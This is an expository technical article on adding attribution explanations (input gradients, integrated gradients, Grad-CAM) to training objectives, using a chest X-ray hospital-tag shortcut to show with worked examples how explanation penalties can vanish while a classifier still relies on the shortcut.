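# Training models against attribution-based explanations: faithfulness and stability

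## What attribution explanations are and how they enter training

An attribution explanation is a set of scores that divides responsibility for a model's output among parts of its input or among its training examples. For an image, the scores usually belong to pixels and form a heatmap called a saliency map. Researchers developed these scores to inspect finished models, but most are differentiable functions of the model's parameters, so a developer can also include them in the training objective and train the model until its scores look right. The central question is whether this training changes what the model relies on or only changes the scores.

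### A classifier and its two gradients

A neural network classifier might receive an X-ray and return a diagnosis. The X-ray is a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one for each pixel. The network combines them with adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$, to produce one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. During training, a loss function compares those probabilities with the correct label $y$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

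Every step from pixels to loss can be differentiated, so two gradients are available. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, gives how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Training computes it by backpropagation, a backward pass through the layers, and then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The gradient of a logit with respect to the input, $\nabla_x s_c$, holds the parameters fixed and gives how the score $s_c$ for class $c$ would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It has one entry per pixel, so it can serve directly as a saliency map.

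### Scores for features and scores for training examples

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines a feature attribution as a vector that distributes credit or blame for one prediction among the input features. The simplest example is the input gradient. Integrated gradients sums gradients along a path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input, and Grad-CAM uses a network's inner layers. Another method uses no gradients and instead covers part of the image with a grey square and records how much the output changes. These methods often disagree, and Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as what counts as the absence of a feature. They conclude that every method makes assumptions.

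Data attribution concerns the training set. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) frames it as the question of how a prediction would change if a particular training example were altered or removed. One can measure the effect of removal directly by retraining the model without that example, but repeating this for every example in a large dataset takes far too much computation. Influence functions estimate the effect from parameter gradients and the curvature of the loss.

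Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, use one notation for feature attribution and data attribution, with $\phi_i(x)$ for the score of feature $i$ and $\psi_j(x)$ for the score of training example $j$. They point out that both kinds use largely the same techniques, such as removing a feature or example, taking a gradient, or fitting a linear approximation, but the two have different uses. If an X-ray classifier makes a mistake, feature attribution might point to a corner of the film, and data attribution might point to the training films that led the classifier to rely on that corner.

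### The hospital tag

X-ray classifiers have gone wrong in roughly this way. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the films from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. AUC is the chance that a random pneumonia case ranks above a random case without pneumonia, so guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on films from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new films from the same two places, but 0.815 on films from Indiana University.

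The researchers then varied the gap in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals while keeping the overall rate constant. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana's. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network scored on films from the training hospitals and the worse it scored on Indiana's. A shortcut behaves this way because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

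Zech and colleagues trained a separate network only to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the films from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film, but those heatmaps describe the hospital network, not the pneumonia network. The token was also far from the only clue, since in a sample of NIH films about 36 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital. The familiar story of a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital tag in the corner instead of from the lungs is therefore a simplification, but a useful one because it makes the vocabulary easy to define.

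### Reliance, faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Reliance is a property of the model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) frames it as whether the answer would change if the concept changed. We can test the tag classifier without a heatmap by erasing the tag, or pasting in one from another hospital, and running the film again. If the probability of pneumonia changes and the edit altered nothing else, the classifier relies on the tag.

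*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model actually relies on. Researchers usually score its plausibility by comparing the saliency map with a mask, in which a person has marked the relevant region. If the tag classifier's map highlights the tag, it is faithful but implausible, and very useful to whoever has to fix the model. A radiologist would find a map that highlights the lungs convincing and be misled. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who takes a convincing explanation of a reoffending prediction for the real grounds. They also want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness,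 because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

Looking at the map does not settle the matter either. As Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, note in a review of 362 works on evaluating explanations, a strange heatmap may come from a flawed model or from a flawed explanation method, and the viewer cannot tell which. (They write "fidelity" for faithfulness and "continuity" for stability.)

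Stability means that the explanation changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. For example, adding faint noise to a chest X-ray should leave the map nearly unchanged. Jacovi and Goldberg connect stability to faithfulness through a common assumption in the field, that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs reached them in a similar way. Under that assumption, an unstable map is evidence that the method is unfaithful. Stability alone is little evidence of faithfulness, since a method that returned the same map for every patient would be perfectly stable.

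Attention to part of an image is easily mistaken for reliance on it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied image networks in which components called attention heads weight different patches of the picture. In a network trained only on general photographs, one head favoured the corner text over the lungs in 123 of 200 COVID-19 X-rays. The pattern remained in 121 of the 123 after full fine-tuning, meaning further training of all the network's layers. When the researchers disabled the same head in a classifier fine-tuned for X-ray diagnosis, 4.9% of predictions changed on films with the corner pattern and 5.2% on the rest. Disabling three suspect heads together changed 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other components carry the same information. The results are equally consistent with a classifier that never used the text for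 its diagnosis. To decide between these explanations, one would have to erase the text and check whether the diagnosis changes.

### The training objective

Training against an explanation adds one term to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}\big(E(f_\theta, x), m\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is an input and $y$ is its correct label. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for wrong answers. $E$ is the attribution method, which takes the model and the input and returns scores, and $m$ is the mask. The explanation loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$, measures how far the scores depart from those the mask specifies, such as by summing the squared scores on pixels marked irrelevant. Training averages both losses over the examples, and $\lambda \geq 0$ sets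 the weight of the explanation loss relative to the task loss. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the unguided model, trained on labels alone. If $\lambda$ is very high, the model may produce acceptable scores but get more answers wrong.

The formula has barely changed in years. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, called the two terms "right answers" and "right reasons" and advised choosing $\lambda$ so that they have similar orders of magnitude. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) uses the same sum for text classifiers, replacing pixels with words that an annotator marked as justifying the label. Fel and colleagues apply it to concepts inside a network. An older, related method, proposed by Drucker and Le Cun in 1992, uses no mask. As Etmann (2019) describes it in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, it penalises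 the squared length of the whole input gradient of the loss, $\lambda \lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} \rVert_2^2$.

A gradient-based attribution is itself a derivative, so training on an explanation loss that contains it requires differentiating a second time. For example, a model with two inputs might compute the pneumonia logit as $s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $x_1$ measures the cloudiness of the lungs and $x_2$ the presence of the tag. The input gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$. A penalty of $\lambda w_2^2$ on the tag's entry has derivative $2\lambda w_2$ with respect to $w_2$, so it shrinks the weight on the tag at each training step. In this model, $w_2$ is both the tag's attribution and the model's reliance on the tag, so reducing the attribution also reduces the reliance.

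In a deep network, each entry of the input gradient depends on the weights of many layers. The software runs one backward pass to get the input gradient, records that computation, and runs a second backward pass through the record to find how each parameter affects the penalty. This is called double backpropagation. It involves second derivatives, but Fel and colleagues explain that it never has to build the Hessian, the full matrix of those derivatives, which would be impossibly big for a large network. They derive the update for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. The update looks like an ordinary backpropagation step multiplied by the current attribution. The penalty's effect on the weights therefore shrinks as the attribution approaches zero and disappears at zero, even if the network still uses the feature. The input gradient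 of a ReLU network also jumps when a unit switches on or off, which makes the penalty jump too. Etmann argues that averaging over a batch of examples keeps this from being much of a problem in practice.

### A changed model or a changed explanation

People put explanations into the loss for three reasons. One is to remove a shortcut. For example, a developer might mark the corner of an X-ray as irrelevant and penalise attribution there, hoping the classifier will then work at other hospitals. The second is to make explanations more stable, which can be done without human masks. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes methods that enforce consistent explanations during training to avoid manual annotation. The third is to make explanations look acceptable to the people who will see them. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) lists better interpretability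 and better performance as separate aims of such training, and a developer can care about interpretability without much concern for performance. Removing a shortcut requires changing the model itself, but changing the explanation is enough if the only goal is a map that a radiologist will accept.

Ross's premise for training on explanations is that if they faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. This argument depends on the explanations being faithful. Training can lower the explanation loss because the model stops using the tag, or because the attribution stops showing the tag while the model still uses it. The objective doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, since the explanation loss depends only on the attribution scores.

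A penalty on the tag's input gradient can vanish while the model still relies on the tag. Suppose the tag is a single feature $t$, equal to 0 on films without a tag and 1 on films with one, and contributes $ct$ to the pneumonia logit. The slope is $c$, so the input gradient exposes the tag. Now replace that contribution with $c(3t^2 - 2t^3)$. The two functions have the same values at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, so the predictions and task loss are unchanged. But the new slope is $6ct(1-t)$, which is zero at both points, so the penalty vanishes even though erasing the tag still lowers the logit by the full $c$. Whether real training finds such solutions is an empirical question, but the objective would reward them. Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that deliberate manipulation can give a model almost any attribution map with negligible change in its predictions.

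The hazard is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) applies this law to agreement between explanations and human masks. It checks reliance separately from the explanation, by testing the trained model on images that contain only the relevant object and on images that contain only the shortcut. For the X-ray classifier, that would mean one set of films with the tag erased and another with only the tag. A model that has stopped using the tag should do no better than guessing on the tag-only films. If it still diagnoses pneumonia from them, only its explanation has changed, even if its saliency maps outline the lungs well.

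## Input gradients and integrated gradients

The input gradient is the simplest score to put into an explanation loss. If $f(x)$ is the logit to be explained, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i^{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

This is a rate of change, and it does not measure how much of the logit the pixel supplied. In a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, the natural measure of that is $w_i x_i$, the weight times the value. Putting the gradient in place of the weight gives gradient times input:

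$$\phi_i^{\text{g}\times\text{i}}(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

These scores add up exactly to the output in the linear model, but usually not in a deep network. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues point out in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that if black is coded as 0, multiplying by the input removes a black ball on a white background from the map, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. The multiplication can also copy the image's edges into the map, making it look sharper than the gradient itself.

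### Noise and SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps are speckled, with bright pixels scattered over parts of the picture that seem unrelated to the label. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle appears because the gradient fluctuates over tiny distances, though it might instead accurately reflect how an odd classifier works. They changed a photograph gradually, by so little in total that the first and last images look identical to a person, and plotted the derivatives for one pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives changed significantly.

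Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\phi^{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 noisy copies hardly changed the maps. In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. They judged this by eye because nobody had a correct map to compare with, so the result suggests that the maps are plausible but doesn't show whether they are faithful.

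### Saturation

Averaging over close neighbours does not help where the function is flat over a wide region. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the function has saturated, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though moving $x$ back to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. SmoothGrad would almost never help if it used noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, a tenth of the range from 0 to 2, because a noisy copy would have to land five standard deviations below 2 to reach the sloped part of the function.

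Integrated gradients (IG) averages the derivative between a baseline and the input, then multiplies by the distance between them. From a baseline of $x = 0$ to an input of $x = 2$, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the interval and 0 over the second, so its average is $\tfrac12$. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives an IG score of 1, which is the whole change in output. The gradient at $x = 2$ is 0 and misses this change.

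The same calculation detects the hospital tag from the previous section, which adds $c(3t^2 - 2t^3)$ to the logit and which a penalty on the input gradient missed. Integrated gradients from $t=0$ (no tag) to $t=1$ (tag) gives $\int_0^1 6c\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = c$, exactly the amount the tag adds to the logit.

### The path integral and completeness

With many features, the baseline $x'$ and the input $x$ are points in a high-dimensional space, and IG travels between them in a straight line, $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$, as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The output changes along the way, and the fundamental theorem of calculus recovers the total change by adding up the rate of change. The chain rule then splits that rate into one term per feature:

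$$f(x) - f(x') = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} f(\gamma(\alpha))\,d\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(\alpha))\,d\alpha.$$

IG gives each feature its own term of the sum:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The scores therefore add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The derivation above is also its proof.

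ReLU networks have kinks where the derivative does not exist, which can break completeness. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that completeness can fail even for a continuous function with derivatives almost everywhere, a condition Sundararajan and colleagues assumed was sufficient. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, which climbs from 0 to 1 but has zero derivative almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0. They prove completeness when the function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its steepness has a limit, and the path does not run along a kink. A ReLU network on a bounded set of inputs meets the first condition but can fail the second, as when the function is $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and the path follows the line $x_1 = x_2$.

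### The axioms and what they single out

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that told a bad attribution method from a bad model, or from the strange images that result when someone deletes pixels. Besides completeness, they list these requirements:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The saturated ReLU shows that gradients fail this.
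- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output on every input get the same scores. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two older methods that pass scores backwards through the layers, fail this one.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output scores zero.
- Linearity: the scores for $af + bg$ are $a$ times the scores for $f$ plus $b$ times the scores for $g$.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

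IG meets all of them (given the conditions on kinks). A path method integrates gradients along a path from baseline to input, straight or not. In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance together, and that the straight line is the only path that always preserves symmetry. They acknowledged one alternative, the Shapley value, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over all orders. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. They called the preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

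Both uniqueness claims were wrong as stated. The first relied on an economics theorem about sharing a project's cost, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption need hold for logits, which can fall as well as rise. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) uses this gap to show that attribution along a path that doubles back on itself can satisfy the four axioms without being an average of attributions along the one-directional paths that the theorem covers. The paper repairs the claim by adding an axiom: if moving features from baseline towards input never lowers the output, no feature may have a negative score.

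The problem with the second claim is that the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values at both ends of the path. A method can therefore satisfy the axiom by taking the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Lerma and Lucas described such a method, though they called it artificial and saw no reason to prefer it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, found sets of axioms that single out IG. Under one set, no feature may reverse direction along the path, and the scores must preserve symmetry and stay the same when a feature's units change, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Only the straight line meets these conditions. IG is therefore unique only relative to axioms that a user may not care about, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist.

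The common axioms already restrict a method a good deal. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, proved that for a smooth $f$, any complete and linear method that satisfies dummy has the form

$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $x_0$ can be any chosen point. Under a mild continuity condition on the method, the size of the remainder is at most proportional to the number of features times the largest curvature of $f$. For a nearly linear model, then, all such methods roughly agree with gradient times input measured from the baseline. For an image with a hundred thousand pixels the bound is loose, and the methods have plenty of room to differ.

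### A product of two features

The methods give different attributions when features interact, as in the minimal example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$. At $(2, 3)$ the output is 6 and the gradient is $(3, 2)$. Gradient times input gives $(2 \times 3,\ 3 \times 2) = (6, 6)$, which sums to 12, twice the output.

From the baseline $(0,0)$, IG follows the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = 3\alpha$, so $\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 3$, and similarly $\mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 3$. From the baseline $(1,1)$, the path is $(1+\alpha, 1+2\alpha)$, which gives $\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 (1 + 2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2$ and $\mathrm{IG}_2 = 2\int_0^1 (1+\alpha)\,d\alpha = 3$. These sum to $6 - 1 = 5$, the change in output from $(1,1)$ to $(2,3)$.

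| Method and baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| IG from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| IG from (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| IG from (0, 3) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| IG from (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 6, and so does setting $x_2$ to 0. If reliance means the effect of removing a feature, gradient times input happens to be right for both features in this example, even though its attributions sum to 12, and IG from $(0,0)$ gives each feature half the correct value. A complete method has to divide a joint effect among the features that produce it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that IG divides a product in proportion to the exponents. With a zero baseline, $x_1$ therefore gets 100/101 of $x_1^{100}x_2$ under IG, but half under the Shapley value.

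This division leaves a gap that an explanation loss could exploit. Let $t$ be 1 on X-rays with a hospital tag and 0 on those without, let $u$ be the cloudiness of the lungs, and let the pneumonia logit be

$$f(t, u) = 4tu - 3t^2u.$$

On a film with the tag this equals $u$, and on a film without it the logit is 0 however cloudy the lungs are. From a baseline of $(0,0)$, the rule for products gives the tag half of the first term and two thirds of the second, for a total of $\tfrac12 \cdot 4u - \tfrac23 \cdot 3u = 0$. Cloudiness gets all the credit. On films without the tag, the tag's score is also zero because $t$ equals its baseline value. A penalty on the tag's IG score would therefore be zero on every film, even though erasing the tag from a film sets the logit to 0. IG can detect reliance on the tag that a flat slope hides from input gradients, but it misses that reliance when positive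 and negative gradients cancel along the path.

### What the baseline assumes

The baselines in the last three rows of the table give outputs of 1, 0 and 0, and the baseline $(0,0)$ also gives 0. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions explain the output itself rather than a difference between outputs. This advice is sensible but doesn't narrow the choice much. The baselines $(0,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(2,0)$ all satisfy it, yet they split the same 6 as $(3,3)$, $(6,0)$ and $(0,6)$, respectively, because each compares the input with a different point. With the baseline $(0,3)$, $x_2$ gets no attribution because it has the same value in the baseline and the input.

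For this reason Sundararajan and colleagues also want the baseline to carry no signal at all. They warn that a photograph of a microscope, slightly altered so that the network gives it a zero score for "elephant", would pass the first test and still contaminate the map. They recommend a black image for image models and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation, although no real sentence corresponds to that. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) relates the choice of baseline to what it means for a feature to be missing, which the mathematics of IG cannot determine.

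With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so integrated gradients gives a blackbird's black plumage no attribution even if the classifier relies on it. A white baseline has the same effect on white pixels. A metal token in the corner of a chest X-ray appears white, so its attribution would be near zero however the classifier used it. An average of the training films could have the same effect if most of them had a token in that corner. With such a baseline, a training penalty on attribution to the corner would be close to zero even if the classifier relied on the token.

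Researchers have tried averaging the results from black and white baselines, using a blurred copy of the image or random noise as the baseline, and drawing baselines at random from the training set. Lundstrom and colleagues give the modified form of completeness that holds for random baselines, in which the scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines. Drawing baselines from the training set avoids the problem of a single colour, but the scores then depend on which images the baselines are drawn from. If nearly all of those images contain the tag, the tag will again look unimportant.

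### Steps along the path

Software cannot usually compute the integral exactly, so it adds up gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

For the product $x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$, this gives each feature $3(1 + 1/m)$ instead of 3, which is 3.3 with 10 steps, 3.15 with 20 and 3.03 with 100. The total is too high by $6/m$, so doubling the steps halves the error. The bound in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), applied to a straight path, limits the error in the total to $L\lVert x - x'\rVert^2/2m$, where $L$ is the greatest rate at which the gradient changes. Here the bound is $6.5/m$, close to the actual error of $6/m$. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the same halving for a variant of IG whose path follows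 assumed causal relations between features.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because the network was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking whether the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ and taking more steps if they don't. The difference between the sum of the scores and $f(x) - f(x')$ is the completeness error. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this error equals the numerical integration error in the total. The check can still miss errors in individual scores, since an overestimate for one pixel can cancel an underestimate for another.

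*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) checks both, for a method that uses a similar integral to divide an output change among 16,384 pathways inside a network. The completeness error was already below 1% of the output change at the smallest number of steps. At 64 steps, the top-ranked pathways overlapped by more than 0.9 with those found at 512 steps, on the vast majority of 1,012 images. Numerical error is therefore manageable when explaining a finished model. It is more of a problem in an explanation loss, because each extra step adds another gradient to compute and differentiate for every training example. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) saves steps by choosing sample points that minimise a bound on the error, which is largest where the gradient changes fastest.

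### Inputs that no camera produced

Adding more steps does not change the path. The path from a black image to a chest film passes through dimmed copies of the film, including some at a tenth or a hundredth of its brightness. If the baseline is another patient's film, the halfway point is two chests superimposed. Hospitals don't produce such images and the network has not trained on them, but its gradients there count as much in the integral as its gradients near the real film. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) argues that even at real inputs, the training data leave the gradient undetermined in directions that lead away from the data.

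Several methods therefore use paths that are not straight. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to avoid noisy gradients. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) follows geodesics, the shortest routes under a distance derived from the model. The genotype study uses a path that goes from one observed person to the next, though it does not claim that staying near real data reduces the numerical error by itself.

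Every such path satisfies completeness, but different paths can give different scores. For $x_1x_2$, a path that first raises $x_1$ from 0 to 2 and then $x_2$ from 0 to 3 gives $(0, 6)$, because the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ changes. If the path depends on the model, the scores for a sum of two models may no longer equal the sum of their scores, since each of the three models may use a different path. A path through realistic inputs seems preferable to one chosen for convenience, but completeness cannot help choose between their results because both satisfy it.

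### What complete and linear scores cannot settle

Suppose three functions of a single feature $x$ each equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$. The first is the saturated ReLU, which is flat at $x = 2$. The second is $x/2$, which is still rising there. The third climbs to 2 at $x = 1$ and is falling at $x = 2$. With a baseline of 0, every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in all three cases, so the score cannot show whether a small increase in $x$ would raise the output.

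*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result about this kind of ambiguity. Suppose a model is a sum of separate functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. Completeness and linearity together then force the score of feature $j$ to be $f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$. Changing $f_j$ near $x_j$ so that it rises or falls there, while keeping its values at $x_j$ and $x'_j$ fixed, leaves every score unchanged. Any rule that uses only the scores to output "rising" or "not rising", perhaps with some randomness, therefore outputs "rising" with the same probability $p$ for both versions of the model. It is right with probability $p$ on one and $1 - p$ on the other, so its average accuracy over the two is $1/2$, the same as a coin toss.

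The argument requires a class of models rich enough to contain both versions, and neural networks meet this requirement easily. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* lists IG and SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value, among the affected methods. Changing the integration path does not avoid the problem, because every path gives the same scores in a model that is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. However, this is a worst-case result. It proves that no way of interpreting the scores works for some pairs of models, but it does not establish how often ordinary training produces such models. IG may still be informative about the networks people build, but only experiments can show this, because the axioms do not guarantee it.

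*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies to feature rankings. When two features carry nearly the same information, such as a hospital's tag and the grain of its films, equally accurate models may depend on either one. No single ranking can then be faithful to all of those models and still place one feature above the other.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem leaves some questions answerable. The gradient gives the effect of an infinitesimal change, which it can do because it is not complete. For a linear model, IG gives $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, from which one can recover the weight if the feature differs from its baseline. A method can also give up both completeness and linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns scores for a language model's internal representations and weights, proves that its scores are neither complete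 nor linear. Adding the same number to all the scores changes nothing, so their sum has no meaning. The theorem therefore does not apply to this method, but that does not show that the method answers questions about local behaviour correctly.

The most direct way around this problem is to run the model again on altered inputs, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the user has decided exactly what to ask. For the X-ray classifier, IG can also measure the tag's effect if the baseline is the same film with the tag erased. Only the tag's pixels differ, so by completeness their scores add up to the change in the logit when the tag is erased. But running the classifier on both films and subtracting the logits gives the same number without computing gradients.

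## Grad-CAM: explanations from inner layers

Input gradients and integrated gradients score each pixel, while Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses one of the network's inner layers to score larger regions. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, or across the previous layer's output, and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map, and a cell in its top left corner corresponds roughly to the top left of the image.

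### The algorithm

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from a class $c$ with logit $s_c$ and a chosen layer with feature maps $A^1, \dots, A^K$, each with $Z$ cells. The method then has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps.
2. Backpropagate from the logit to the chosen layer, which gives the derivative of $s_c$ with respect to every cell of every map.
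3. Average the derivatives over each map, so that map $k$ gets a single weight, $\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial s_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results, and replace negative values with zero.
5. Enlarge the small grid to the size of the image by interpolation.

Before enlargement, the map is

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

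For example, take two 2-by-2 feature maps with weights $0.5$ and $-0.25$:

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} - 0.25\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0 & -0.5\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\;\mathrm{ReLU}\;}\; \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The heatmap is bright in the top left. The bottom right, where the second filter responded strongly and counted against the class, looks the same as the two cells where neither filter responded.

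The averaging in step 3 comes from an older method, CAM, which works only for networks that average each feature map down to one number and then apply a single linear layer. In such a network, $s_c = \sum_k w_k^c \cdot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$, so the derivative is $w_k^c/Z$ in every cell of map $k$ and averaging loses no information. Many widely used networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, have this form. Grad-CAM applies the same procedure to networks without this form.

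Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a gender shortcut in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The training pictures came from an image search, and 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After they added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, which supports the diagnosis that the network had relied on gender. Their more systematic evidence is weaker. On 2,510 photographs, Grad-CAM's maps had a rank correlation of only 0.254 with maps made by covering patches of the image and recording the change in the output. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that works at the level of pixels, scored lower, at 0.168.

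### What averaging hides

If the later layers treat positions differently, the gradients vary across a feature map and their average can mislead. Suppose a map has two cells with activations $[1, 1]$ and gradients $[2, -2]$. The average gradient is 0, so the map gets weight 0 and the heatmap is empty. But the products of activation and gradient are 2 and $-2$, so if the rest of the network is linear, removing the first activation lowers the logit by 2 and removing the second raises it by 2. If the first cell lay over a hospital tag, a penalty on Grad-CAM there would be zero even though the model relies on the tag.

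The opposite error is also possible. With gradients $[2, 0]$ the weight is 1 and the heatmap is $[1, 1]$, so the second cell looks as important as the first even though the logit does not depend on it. A training penalty on that cell would penalize a dependence that does not exist.

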